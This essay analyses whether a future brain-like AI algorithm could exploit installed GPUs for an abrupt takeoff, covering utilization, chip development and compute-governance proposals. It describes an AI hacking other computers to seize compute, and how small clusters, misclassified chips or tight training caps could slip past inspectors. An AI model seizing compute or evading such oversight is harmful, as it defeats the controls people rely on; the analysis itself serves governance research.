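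In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) combines the two explanations. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its fleet kept growing. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of saved-up research at once, and then trained progressively larger models on compute it already had. Five or six months separated the first of these models from GPT-6.2, which is enough time for one of the largest training runs, since outsiders usually estimate that these take three or four months. gw calls this account "the null hypothesis to beat" but doesn't claim to know that it happened.

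This would be a small hardware overhang inside one company. The chips were available, but a software problem kept pretraining from using them well, and progress was unusually fast once engineers fixed it. It would also mean the problem lasted two years even though the company had some of the world's best engineers and they knew the algorithm extremely well.

The evidence for such a sharp change is imperfect. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* calls this explanation unlikely, but points out that OpenAI's newer models divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4 and that the published losses may not correct for this. Even while the curve was flat before 2026, OpenAI could have been using better methods to reach the same loss with smaller, cheaper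 models. The curve also leaves out RL, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own figures.

### How a poorly suited algorithm would differ

Folding@home's new volunteers received a program that scientists had been improving for twenty years, and their computers never had to communicate with each other. A brain-like learner would begin as a prototype, and its parts would have to exchange signals constantly. The project's two weeks are therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly people can distribute copies of a finished system, but a poor guide to how quickly they could train one.

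Transformers were ready to run when Ethereum mining cards became available for other work, but the cards lacked the memory and connections for large ones, and programming could not add either. Data center GPUs have far more of both, so an unfamiliar algorithm would more likely be held back by its own memory access and a lack of tuned software, which engineers can work on. The mining cards would be a closer comparison if each copy of a brain-like system had to store its own 100 terabytes.

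Anthropic took over chips at Colossus 1 and used them for the same kind of model they had already been running. The deal shows that a developer can rent 2 percent of the world's AI compute in one transaction if the owner is willing. A developer with an unfamiliar algorithm would still have to make it work on three types of GPU after signing the contract.

OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 used the same basic algorithm as before, on chips designed for it. If gw is right, problems with scaling up this familiar method caused the two-year delay, and an unfamiliar method would probably have more. However, AI agents can now do much of the engineering, which they couldn't in 2024.

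Reinforcement learning (RL) is the closest precedent, because companies knowingly moved their chips to a less efficient kind of work and gained from it. But that work was perhaps four times less efficient, whereas the brain simulations ran at about 0.004 percent of peak performance, ten thousand times below the 40 percent assumed for transformers. No company has yet moved a fleet to a program that uses so little of its capacity.

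## Whether spare hardware would make the change abrupt

Suppose the hardware problems turn out to be small, so that a new algorithm runs on installed GPUs at 10 percent utilization and the company that holds it can use 300,000 H100e. That is a great deal of computing power, but AI might still improve over several years instead of leaping ahead within weeks. In its definition of a hardware overhang, AI Impacts claims only that one "might amplify the impact" of human-level AI. The pace depends a lot on how the algorithm became so good and on what its weaker versions could already do with the same chips.

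### Hardware that waits for software

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a forecast by several AI researchers that cheap computers would soon exceed the processing power of a human brain and that software with human-level abilities would follow within about two decades, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060. Critics usually attack the claim about software, since people can have fast computers without knowing how to write an intelligent program. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), which summarizes the argument, notes that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI.

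"Singularity" here means a period in which AI improves itself very rapidly. On this argument, how sharply it begins depends on whether hardware or software arrives last. If researchers have the software early, the first human-level AI will need about the most powerful computer they can afford. They will have little capacity left for extra copies, and further growth will require more hardware. If the software comes late, computers will already be more powerful than such an AI needs. Its developers could then run many copies, or very fast ones, as soon as they had the first. Sandberg concludes that an early singularity would be gradual and a late one sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but gradual one.

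Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, made a similar prediction the next year. He expected the first AI to run on a computer "several orders of magnitude faster than needed for human level intelligence" (quoted in *future technology merger or trainwreck*, 2011).

The argument is sound if the software does nothing useful until it is complete. But a late singularity could be smooth if the software arrived in pieces and each piece was useful on the hardware of its day. Transformers developed roughly this way. Companies bought most of the present fleet because each larger model was worth running, so the chips didn't sit idle, and they are an overhang only for an algorithm that nobody has found yet.

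### The debate over emulated brains

Two years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated how suddenly AI could take off, with contributions from Carl Shulman. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Part of it concerns brain emulation, in which engineers scan a particular person's brain and copy it in software. Emulation raises the same question about spare computers, although an emulation isn't a brain-like algorithm as defined here, since nobody would need to understand how it learns.

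Hanson expected a project to begin with an expensive emulation and then cut corners to make it cheaper. The first several orders of magnitude of savings would come easily, but most later improvements would be small and hard to find. Rivals would learn from leaks, and the leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead. Hanson cited Doug Engelbart as a precedent. Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, and he wanted to use better tools to build still better ones, but the team lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

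Shulman replied that the emulations could do the research themselves. Once an emulated engineer cost less to run than a human engineer's salary, the project would be short of computers instead of experts. Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) puts this in a simple model:

new knowledge per year = h × e

Here h is the amount of hardware and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge is measured in researcher-years, and e rises as knowledge accumulates.

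Suppose 4,000 people work for five years to build the first affordable emulation, a total of 20,000 researcher-years, and that e grows with the square root of knowledge, so doubling e takes four times as much knowledge. If the project has enough hardware for 20,000 emulated researchers, e doubles in two years, again in four more, and a third time in another eight. With a hundred times as much hardware, the same three doublings take 7, 15 and 29 days. Research gets harder at the same rate in both cases, but with more hardware e rises eightfold in less than two months.

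The model probably exaggerates how much extra researchers help. It treats a year's work by 10,000 people as equal to ten years' work by 1,000, but according to Sandberg's 2010 summary, the larger group would likely get less done. Researchers have to wait for one experiment before they can design the next, and their experiments use some of the same computers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". It shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless this time rapidly approaches zero.

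Hanson objected that wealth from selling emulations wouldn't by itself give the leader an advantage in research, because rivals could invest too. Yudkowsky answered that the leader would get its researchers at cost while everyone else paid the market price. He also doubted that programmers could make emulations a thousand times cheaper without understanding brains well enough to improve them.

Shulman thought a government could get the computers by assigning its server farms to the project. He thought a private company could sell games, books and music that its emulations made, or negotiate secretly with a few billionaires. Today's frontier developers wouldn't need such schemes, since they already control hundreds of thousands of chips.

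Leaks would affect who leads more than how abrupt the change is. If a discovery spread to five companies within three months, none might dominate the others, but all five could use their chips to run it. The world would then change faster than if one company had kept the secret.

### The weaker version that came first

The main objection to a sudden jump in capability is that the new algorithm would have predecessors. If a company used spare chips to build a very capable system, it or a rival could have used the same chips slightly earlier to build a slightly less capable one, with a slightly worse algorithm or poorer training data. A weaker system would have come before that. The spare hardware helps every version, so it doesn't create a gap between one version and the next.

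A small improvement in an AI's hacking ability could produce a large jump in its computing power. The AI gains nothing until it can break into other computers, but then it may use each stolen machine to help steal more. Running a program on chips its owner already controls involves no such threshold.

A defender of the jump can reply that the predecessor might lack the essential insight and so be unable to use the chips well, however many there were. The first program with the insight would then be far ahead of everything before it. The objection therefore works only if the algorithm's efficiency comes from many insights of moderate value rather than mostly from one.

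Byrnes expects brain-like AI to become vastly superhuman through larger size, higher speed and copying. He discusses a related argument that he associates with Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who wrote the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". In this argument, developers would use these advantages before the AI reached human level, to make up for whatever it still did badly. For example, a system with poor judgment could try a problem a thousand times. By the time its judgment was as good as a person's, it would already be fast and widely copied, and no easy source of further improvement would remain.

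Ryan Greenblatt, the first commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, considers an inefficient first version of the algorithm that would need 10²⁷ operations. A million H100-equivalent GPUs running at 10 percent utilization could do this in about four months, while a gaming card would need hundreds of thousands of years. Greenblatt therefore predicts that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a huge cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

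On this view, a large fleet makes progress more gradual because it lets companies use versions of the algorithm that would otherwise be too inefficient to matter. Developers could also combine an early version with a language model or train it on a lot of human writing. Greenblatt forecasts a takeoff lasting six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about whether imitation would help, and neither can test this without the algorithm. Byrnes doubts that it would. A language model that sees people say something starts saying it in similar situations, whereas a person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means. Byrnes thinks that forcing a learner that works like a person to repeat the remark would get in the way of understanding. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from imitation, and that the developers need only find some way to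 use the data.

Another commenter argues that evolution could build the brain only through changes that were each useful when they appeared, so if the brain depends on twenty innovations, a program with five of them should already do something. The commenter concedes that one of the twenty could account for most of the value. Someone else points out that engineers who copy a finished machine don't have to follow its inventors' order. A person copying a modern steam engine part by part might have nothing that worked until the last part was in place.

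Animals at the early stages of evolution also had to compete only with other animals. A program as capable as a mouse would be a remarkable scientific result, but a company wouldn't take chips away from language models to run it.

### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes expects superintelligence within two years of the new method first doing something impressive that language models can't. In the fastest case, a single training run would pass both milestones in the same week. *AI 2027*, a scenario by other forecasters, also has a fast takeoff, but it assumes millions of person-years of research over the same range of ability. Byrnes expects 30 person-years at most, and doesn't think the AI would need to improve itself for the takeoff to be sharp.

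Byrnes compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for Go and other board games. AlphaZero started from nothing and had to reach the level of a skilled human on its own, but going well beyond that level took little further research. A language model gets much of its ability from human writing, so it becomes useful early and then runs short of examples to imitate. A brain-like system would have to work out far more for itself. Byrnes thinks anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would also have stopped it from becoming impressive.

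He puts the burden of proof on people who expect a slow takeoff. They need to name an obstacle that takes a long time to remove and that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't see what that obstacle would be.

Greenblatt's answer, poor efficiency, meets these conditions. A system a thousand times less efficient than a brain could still do impressive work on a large cluster, but its owner couldn't run many copies or a much larger version, and might need years to improve it. Byrnes couldn't think of an obstacle, but that is weak evidence that none exists, since he says nobody knows how the cortex works.

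Byrnes's reply to the efficiency problem is that researchers would have a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers. Once they understood the broad outline of the brain's method, they could look up the details whenever they got stuck. This would help, though knowing how neurons connect doesn't always reveal why they connect that way. Greenblatt points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but reaching today's models took many years of research. Byrnes added in 2026 that language models needed a long series of improvements because they rely on data and compute, and that this wouldn't recur in a brain-like system. He may be right, but he is using evidence about transformers to predict how an algorithm he has never seen would develop.

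IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* argues against seven possible limits on how fast intelligence could grow, taken from a list by Sandberg: economic growth, investment, gathering information from experiments, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays. A large installed fleet mostly removes the investment and hardware supply limits for the first year or two. It does much less to ease the limits from slow experiments and complicated software.

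### Where the months could go

The first possible delay is that nobody notices the method. Byrnes expects it to stay obscure until shortly before it becomes powerful, much as probabilistic programming is today, with some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses. Several years could pass this way without counting toward his two years, which begin only with impressive results. The installed GPUs would not help during that time, because their owners would have no reason to lend them. Outsiders would then see a sudden change even if the researchers had been making steady progress for a decade.

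Next, engineers have to make the program run well on many chips. This could take weeks for a method that already uses large matrices, or more than a year for one that needs redesigning. Byrnes expects researchers to finish most of this work while the method is still obscure, because nobody would wait a year for a training run if a few months of programming could shorten it. With coding agents, even a small group might be able to do this work. But a group with ten chips has little reason to solve the problems of running on 100,000, and may not discover some of them until it tries to use that many.

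Byrnes expects training from scratch to adult human level to take a couple of weeks, and imagines researchers using something like ten H100s. At his figure of 2 × 10²² operations and 10 percent utilization, ten H100s would need 231 days, and finishing in two weeks would take about 165 chips. At 0.1 percent utilization, it would take 16,500, which a frontier developer has but a small group doesn't. An installed fleet could therefore make two-week training possible even at poor utilization, provided the work could be divided among that many chips.

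The number of full-length runs that must be done in sequence may matter more than the length of each. If a team needs one month to adapt its software and then two successive runs of two weeks, it finishes in two months. If it needs a year for the software and then five successive runs of four months, it takes 32 months, longer than Byrnes's upper limit. A larger fleet lets the team try more variations at each stage, but it still has to learn from the fourth run before starting the fifth.

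Selling the finished system to the public could take months or years, as Hanson expected, while regulators approved it and businesses reorganized around it. Byrnes doubts that developers would wait for this, because they wouldn't need revenue to pay for more chips and their engineers could make better use of their time by making the system smarter. In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he said he expected "catastrophe or utopia sooner than job loss."

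Hanson's and Byrnes's predictions are compatible, because a system could become superhuman inside one company long before it affected most workplaces. Its developers might also hold it back for safety testing. Byrnes thinks this would cause a delay of months at best, and only if one group had a long lead and kept the algorithm secret.

### One step of a thousand, or ten of two

A numerical example shows how much the abruptness of the change depends on the size of each efficiency gain. Suppose the best version of an algorithm today needs 1,000 H100s to run one human-level copy at human speed, and the final version, five years from now, will need only one. In one timeline, researchers make the whole improvement in a single discovery at the end of the fifth year. In the other, they double the efficiency every six months, for a total gain of 1,024 times after ten doublings. The table compares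 a group that has 300 chips with a company that has 300,000, and holds the number of chips and their utilization constant. A value of 0.3 means one copy running at three-tenths of human speed.

| Time | Single step, 300 chips | Single step, 300,000 chips | Ten steps, 300 chips | Ten steps, 300,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 300 | 0.3 | 300 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 300 | 1.2 | 1,200 |
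| 2 years | 0.3 | 300 | 4.8 | 4,800 |
| 3 years | 0.3 | 300 | 19 | 19,200 |
| 4 years | 0.3 | 300 | 77 | 76,800 |
| 5 years | 300 | 300,000 | 307 | 307,200 |

The larger fleet multiplies every entry by 1,000, which keeps the proportions of each timeline the same but changes when the copies become numerous enough to matter. Suppose the company employs 3,000 human researchers and each copy is as productive as one of them. With a single discovery, the copies go from a tenth of the human staff to a hundred times its size all at once. With gradual progress, they modestly outnumber the humans by the end of the second year, and people have three more years to respond before there are 300,000 copies. With 300 chips, the copies never much exceed a tenth of the human staff in either timeline.

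The timeline so far assumes that the copies do no research on the algorithm. If they do, and research speeds up in proportion to the total number of researchers, the company with 300,000 chips completes its ten steps in about 23 months instead of 60. The first five steps take 20 months and the last five take three. With 300 chips, the ten steps still take 59 months. A large fleet can therefore make the last steps abrupt even when no single discovery is large.

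This depends on how long each experiment takes. If every step requires at least one four-month training run, the company needs about 43 months, and the last seven steps come four months apart. The number of copies would still double with each step, but the steps would stop coming faster.

Byrnes would dispute the first row of the table. He doesn't expect anyone to have 300 inefficient human-level copies years before the discovery, because he thinks a program that lacks the main insight can't reach human level on any number of chips. In that case, the number of copies stays at zero until the discovery, then jumps to as many as the fleet can run. Greenblatt thinks the row is about right. They disagree mainly about the algorithm, so more information about the fleet wouldn't settle the disagreement.

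### What stronger language models change

A new algorithm can get chips only if it does something at least as well as language models do. Suppose it starts out needing as many operations as a transformer for the same work, and doubles its efficiency every six months. If transformers become three times as efficient each year, the new algorithm's efficiency relative to theirs grows by only a third each year. If it achieves 10 percent utilization and transformers achieve 40 percent, it would need nearly five years to match them on the same chips. Until then, a company would have no commercial reason to run it on a large cluster unless it could do something that transformers couldn't do at all.

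This weakens Greenblatt's argument for gradual progress. Early versions might never run on the fleet, because language models would be a better use of the chips. A version good enough to displace them might already be fairly efficient, so moving the fleet to it would produce a larger jump. Chip owners would readily switch to a discovery worth a factor of 1,000, so competition from strong language models holds back algorithms that improve gradually much more than sudden breakthroughs. A leading laboratory could still bet on an early version for research reasons, as Alexander expects.

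Language models might also find the algorithm. In 2025 Byrnes expected them to remain research tools like PyTorch or a search engine. He argued that an important idea can stay hidden despite a large reward, and gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's newer models have since begun producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, so language models may be able to help find such ideas. But a learning algorithm may be harder to check than a proof, because testing it may take a long training run.

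In the interview with Shapira, Byrnes admitted he was probably surprised by how much language models could do. He still thought they couldn't keep building new concepts on other new concepts, because what they work out while running isn't stored in their weights. As a test, he imagined millions of them in a sealed virtual world for thousands of years with no new training data. Humans in that position invented language, science and a global economy, and he doubts that language models would. But Shapira pointed out that a developer can retrain its models on what they discover. Finding one algorithm is also a far smaller task than rebuilding civilization.

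If a language model found the algorithm, it would probably do so at a frontier developer that already had chips, engineers and coding agents. That would shorten several of the delays at once, because the developer would notice the result sooner than a university group would, and its agents could start adapting the program immediately.

The jump would also start from a higher level. Suppose the company has 3,000 researchers, and its language models already do the work of another 30,000 on other chips. Adding 300,000 brain-like copies would then increase its research capacity about tenfold, instead of a hundredfold. Byrnes had compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt similarly argued that if the analogy holds, language models will automate a substantial share of human work before anything replaces them. Byrnes answers that a million very fast copies of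 a superhuman thinker could outbid or overpower all the weaker systems that came before, however many there were.

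## What changes if the algorithm needs new chips

Running a million fast copies of the algorithm requires chips that can run it. GPUs might run a brain-like algorithm well, badly but well enough to show that it works, or too slowly to be useful. How much warning outsiders get depends largely on which of these is true.

At 10 percent utilization, a company with 300,000 H100e can run 300,000 copies at human speed as soon as its software is ready.

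If scattered memory reads limit utilization to 0.01 percent, each copy needs about 1,000 H100s, which cost $24 million a year to rent at October's price. No business would pay that for ordinary office work, but a frontier developer could afford to test whether the method works. Byrnes's training run of 2 × 10²² operations would take 77 days on 30,000 H100s if the work divided well among them. The whole fleet could then run about 300 copies. If those copies did original science, the company would have a strong reason to order better chips.

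Some programs would be too slow however many GPUs the company used. On 14,012 GPUs, Lu and colleagues' simulated brain ran at least 65 times slower than a real one. A learner at that speed would need at least 1,300 years to gain 20 years of experience. An inefficient early version of a program could be just as impractical. At 0.01 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy all 300,000 H100s for about 1,000 years.

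| How GPUs run the algorithm | Overhang on 300,000 H100e | Likely delay | Who can act first | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well (10% utilization) | 300,000 copies | Weeks to more than a year, for software | Anyone with a few hundred GPUs | Perhaps nothing before the results |
| Badly (0.01%) | 300 copies | Months for the first copies, then the wait for new chips | A frontier developer or large cloud company | Surprising results, then chip orders |
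| Too slowly to train | None | The whole wait for new chips | A company with chip designers, money and access to a factory | Chip orders with no results to explain them |

If GPUs are too slow for the new algorithm, the first powerful AI is expensive and rare, as in the alternative AI Impacts describes, but it might not stay rare for long. If new chips had an H100's peak speed, enough memory, and 40 percent utilization on the algorithm, five could do Byrnes's training run in about four months.

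### The wait for a new chip

OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, is a recent example of fast chip development. Design began in mid-2024 (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026, *OpenAI Jalapeño*), and OpenAI (2026) planned the first installations for the end of 2026, about two and a half years later. OpenAI used its own models to speed up parts of the design. Better models may shorten the design stage further, but they can do less to shorten manufacturing.

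Many people outside a company learn about such a project before it is finished. Broadcom turned OpenAI's design into a chip that factories could make, and Celestica worked on the circuit boards and racks. Shan and colleagues recall that rumors of a finished design circulated for some time before OpenAI released details. In December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported negotiations over a data center with room for about 300 megawatts of the chips, or about a sixth of the power capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

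New chips are easiest to detect at the factories that make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that are necessary for making AI chips. A government with access to these factories' order books could learn of a new chip design long before anyone installed the chips.

However, outsiders might have two years of warning and not recognize it, even if they knew about the chip, because a chip designed for a brain-like algorithm could pass for another language-model chip. The engineers who noticed its unusual memory would probably have signed confidentiality agreements.

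Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that delays add up as a company expands its computing, so larger projects take longer. It also finds that uncertainty about returns keeps investors from paying for everything at once. That would be a serious obstacle if GPUs couldn't run the new algorithm at all, because its discoverer would be asking for money without a working system to show.

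### What the old fleet would still provide

A company that needed new chips could keep much of the infrastructure built for the old ones. Removing 300,000 H100s would free about 435 megawatts of power, along with the building and the grid connection. The cooling might need changes. Scher and Thiergart note that some of the newest AI chips require liquid cooling, while some H100s use air.

Ordinary server memory, storage drives, and the switches and optical fiber that connect servers could also stay. Removing the GPUs would mean removing most of the fast links inside servers, along with the fastest memory, which manufacturers seal into the same package as the GPU.

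The owner might prefer to leave the GPUs where they are, since they could keep earning money by running language models. New chips would then go into new buildings.

Factories that make GPUs can also make other advanced chips, so as the AI industry expands, it could later produce more chips of a new design. If manufacturers ship the equivalent of 33 million H100s in 2026, 1 percent of that production capacity could make chips with the combined peak speed of about 330,000 H100s. That would be enough to run about 330,000 copies of the algorithm, at one copy per chip.

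### Why there could be two jumps

An algorithm that runs badly on GPUs could change the world's effective computing power twice, first when it runs on existing GPUs and again when chips that suit it arrive. Suppose the company running 300 copies on its GPUs orders a chip that keeps connection strengths next to its arithmetic units and reaches 10 percent utilization. If the chip's peak speed equals an H100's, it does the work of 1,000 GPUs on this algorithm. A first shipment of 3,000 chips would run 3,000 copies, ten times as many as the company's whole GPU fleet.

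The first jump would come from a software discovery, possibly with no warning to outsiders, though weaker earlier algorithms might make it less abrupt, as they might on any hardware. The second would follow a chip delivery schedule that suppliers, and perhaps governments, knew in advance. Results from the first jump would also help raise money for the second by removing investors' main doubt.

Engineers would probably narrow the gap between GPUs and the new chip while they waited for it. If they found a way for copies to share weights and raised utilization on GPUs to 0.5 percent, the new chip would be only 20 times better than a GPU instead of 1,000. The 300 copies could help with this work and with designing the chip. The chips would also arrive over several quarters, so the second jump might be a steep rise over that period instead of a sudden one.

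### Altman's case for hurrying

People have also used the idea of an overhang to argue for developing AI quickly. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would probably be slower if it began sooner, "due to less of a compute overhang".

Altman's reasoning, as Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* explains it, is much like Shulman and Sandberg's argument that while chips are scarce, their supply limits how quickly the first human-level AI can improve. Obsolete points out that this is inconsistent with what Altman reportedly did a year after making the argument, when he tried to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips, which would have enlarged the overhang.

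Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* that if one gaming card can run a human-level system, it was already too late to prevent an overhang by hurrying. People had by then bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s, apparently mostly for gaming PCs, and Byrnes estimated that each card could probably run one copy.

It could still limit the overhang's size. At one copy per H100e, the fleet at the end of 2026 could run tens of millions of copies, hundreds of times as many as those 130,000 cards could. Each further year of delay would multiply the number by about 2.6. The difference matters a lot to someone who fears how quickly an enormous number of copies could do research, but hardly at all to someone who fears that a single careless group will run a dangerous system.

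Altman's argument fits transformers best, because companies already train them on as many chips as they can get. It gives no reason to develop transformers faster for the sake of some other algorithm, since companies would do that by buying more chips, which would enlarge the overhang for whatever comes later. If the new algorithm can't run on GPUs at all, the number of GPUs makes no difference, and waiting would enlarge the overhang only by adding factories, buildings and power.

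### Pausing chip purchases

If governments stopped all purchases of AI chips for a year, starting at the end of 2026, the total sold would stay at about 53 million H100e instead of growing to about 138 million. If the algorithm ran well on GPUs, the pause would cut the possible number of copies by a factor of 2.6, but there could still be tens of millions.

A pause would be much more effective against an algorithm that GPUs run badly, because the overhang would be smaller. The discoverer could still use installed GPUs to prove that the method worked, but couldn't buy the chips for the second jump until the pause ended. If GPUs couldn't run the algorithm at all, the pause would delay even the first system.

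It would also have to cover the chips the new algorithm needs. Scher and Thiergart adopt the definition of an advanced chip in US export controls, which depends on total performance, performance density, or whether the maker sells it for data centers. A chip designed for memory access instead of matrix multiplication could have a low peak speed. Its maker might then be able to keep it outside the definition by selling it for something other than data centers.

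### Watching large clusters

Many proposals for governing AI depend on inspectors watching large clusters, because training a leading transformer takes many thousands of chips. Better algorithms reduce that number, so inspectors have to watch ever smaller clusters to detect the training of equally capable models. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, at the usual estimate of a threefold improvement each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024.

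A new algorithm with a 250-fold advantage would deliver roughly five years of such progress at once. A job that would otherwise need 10,000 H100s would need only 40. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and they think a government could hide a site of that size. At that rate, 40 H100s would draw about as much power as 44 homes.

Whether one of their most promising proposals would work depends on utilization. Inspectors would allow groups of perhaps 128 chips with fast links to each other, but would restrict each group's connection to the outside. A group could then send text to users but couldn't exchange the large updates needed to join a bigger training run. However, 128 H100s could do Byrnes's training run by themselves in 18 days at 10 percent utilization, compared with about 50 years at 0.01 percent.

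Poor performance on GPUs would help inspectors in another way. Developers can increasingly train transformers across distant sites, so Scher and Thiergart worry that 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each could secretly act as one. A brain-like learner might be much harder to divide across sites. At a hundred times human speed, a one-millisecond step would take only 10 microseconds, in which light travels about two kilometers through optical fiber. If all the learner's parts had to exchange signals at every step, they would need to be at a single site.

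AI 2040, a proposal for slowing AI development by treaty, relies on the current concentration of chips. In a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that countries could declare to one another, and that a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with open projects.

That is plausible as long as everyone uses similar algorithms. But the remaining 1 percent of 53 million H100e is about 500,000. A group with a hundredth of that and a 250-fold advantage would have the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s running transformers, slightly more than Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025. The 99 percent probably also excludes gaming cards, which would matter if Byrnes is right.

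Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train superintelligence once the method is known. In *Foom & Doom 1* he calls it "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where the giant data centers are and what they are running. Even if training remained expensive, he expects someone to eventually leak the finished weights, which many groups could afford to run or modify.

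The usual answer is that large companies would still have better systems, because a more efficient algorithm also helps whoever has the most chips. Scher and Thiergart call this the performance effect, and say it lets inspectors who care only about the most capable AI concentrate on the largest users. Byrnes objects that a system able to design a pandemic is dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere, and that the owners of the better one might not use it to protect everyone else. He compares this to the failure of powerful governments full of intelligent people to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

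### Limits on training runs

A government can also limit the number of operations in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets the maximum at 10²⁴. This limit is deliberately below the level at which AI is expected to be dangerous, partly to leave a margin in case algorithms improve. The document notes that models trained with about 10²² operations have so far seemed harmless.

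Byrnes's brain-like system would take 2 × 10²² operations, a fiftieth of the maximum. That number would be the same on any chip, but the chip time would depend on utilization. At 0.01 percent utilization, the run would take 56 million H100-hours, about 21 times the chip time of DeepSeek-V3's training, and inspectors who kept records of chip time would almost certainly notice it. At 10 percent, it would take 56,000 H100-hours, which would be much easier to hide. For an algorithm that runs badly on GPUs, governments would do better to limit chip time than operations.

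Ordinary progress also makes a fixed limit less effective over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep blocking the same systems after three years, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² at the slowest rate and about 5 × 10¹⁸ at the fastest. *The Closing Window* concludes that this kind of governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

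Regulators may also not know how efficient the best methods are. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the computing needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers. Individual developers' own techniques made a difference of up to 61 times, compared with 7.5 times for improvements that all developers shared. A limit based on published methods could therefore be far too high for a developer with better private ones.

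Limits on computing can slow this erosion. Researchers need chips to test new ideas, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. Gundlach and colleagues add that if the biggest gains appear only in large runs, developers who can't do them may not discover those gains.

Forethought concludes from such gains that a firm limit on training runs would last longer than the usual estimate of threefold annual efficiency gains implies. By its estimate, efficiency would have doubled only about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. After five years, threefold annual gains would make a limit 243 times too high, while doubling every 13 months would make it only about 25 times too high. Forethought also concludes that this would reduce the need to ban research on algorithms, which the draft treaty also proposes.

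Second, governments would struggle to slow algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow. Forethought's example is AI 2040, a plan that would do both, increasing the largest runs from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035. With that much compute, even a crude version of a method whose advantage grows with scale would stand out.

Both conclusions depend on future gains resembling the transformer's. Byrnes expects a method that is already efficient in small runs, and Forethought's slower rate comes almost entirely from one discovery, the transformer. Another discovery as large could use up a limit's whole safety margin at once. If it also ran well on GPUs, a small group could use it without ordering any chips.
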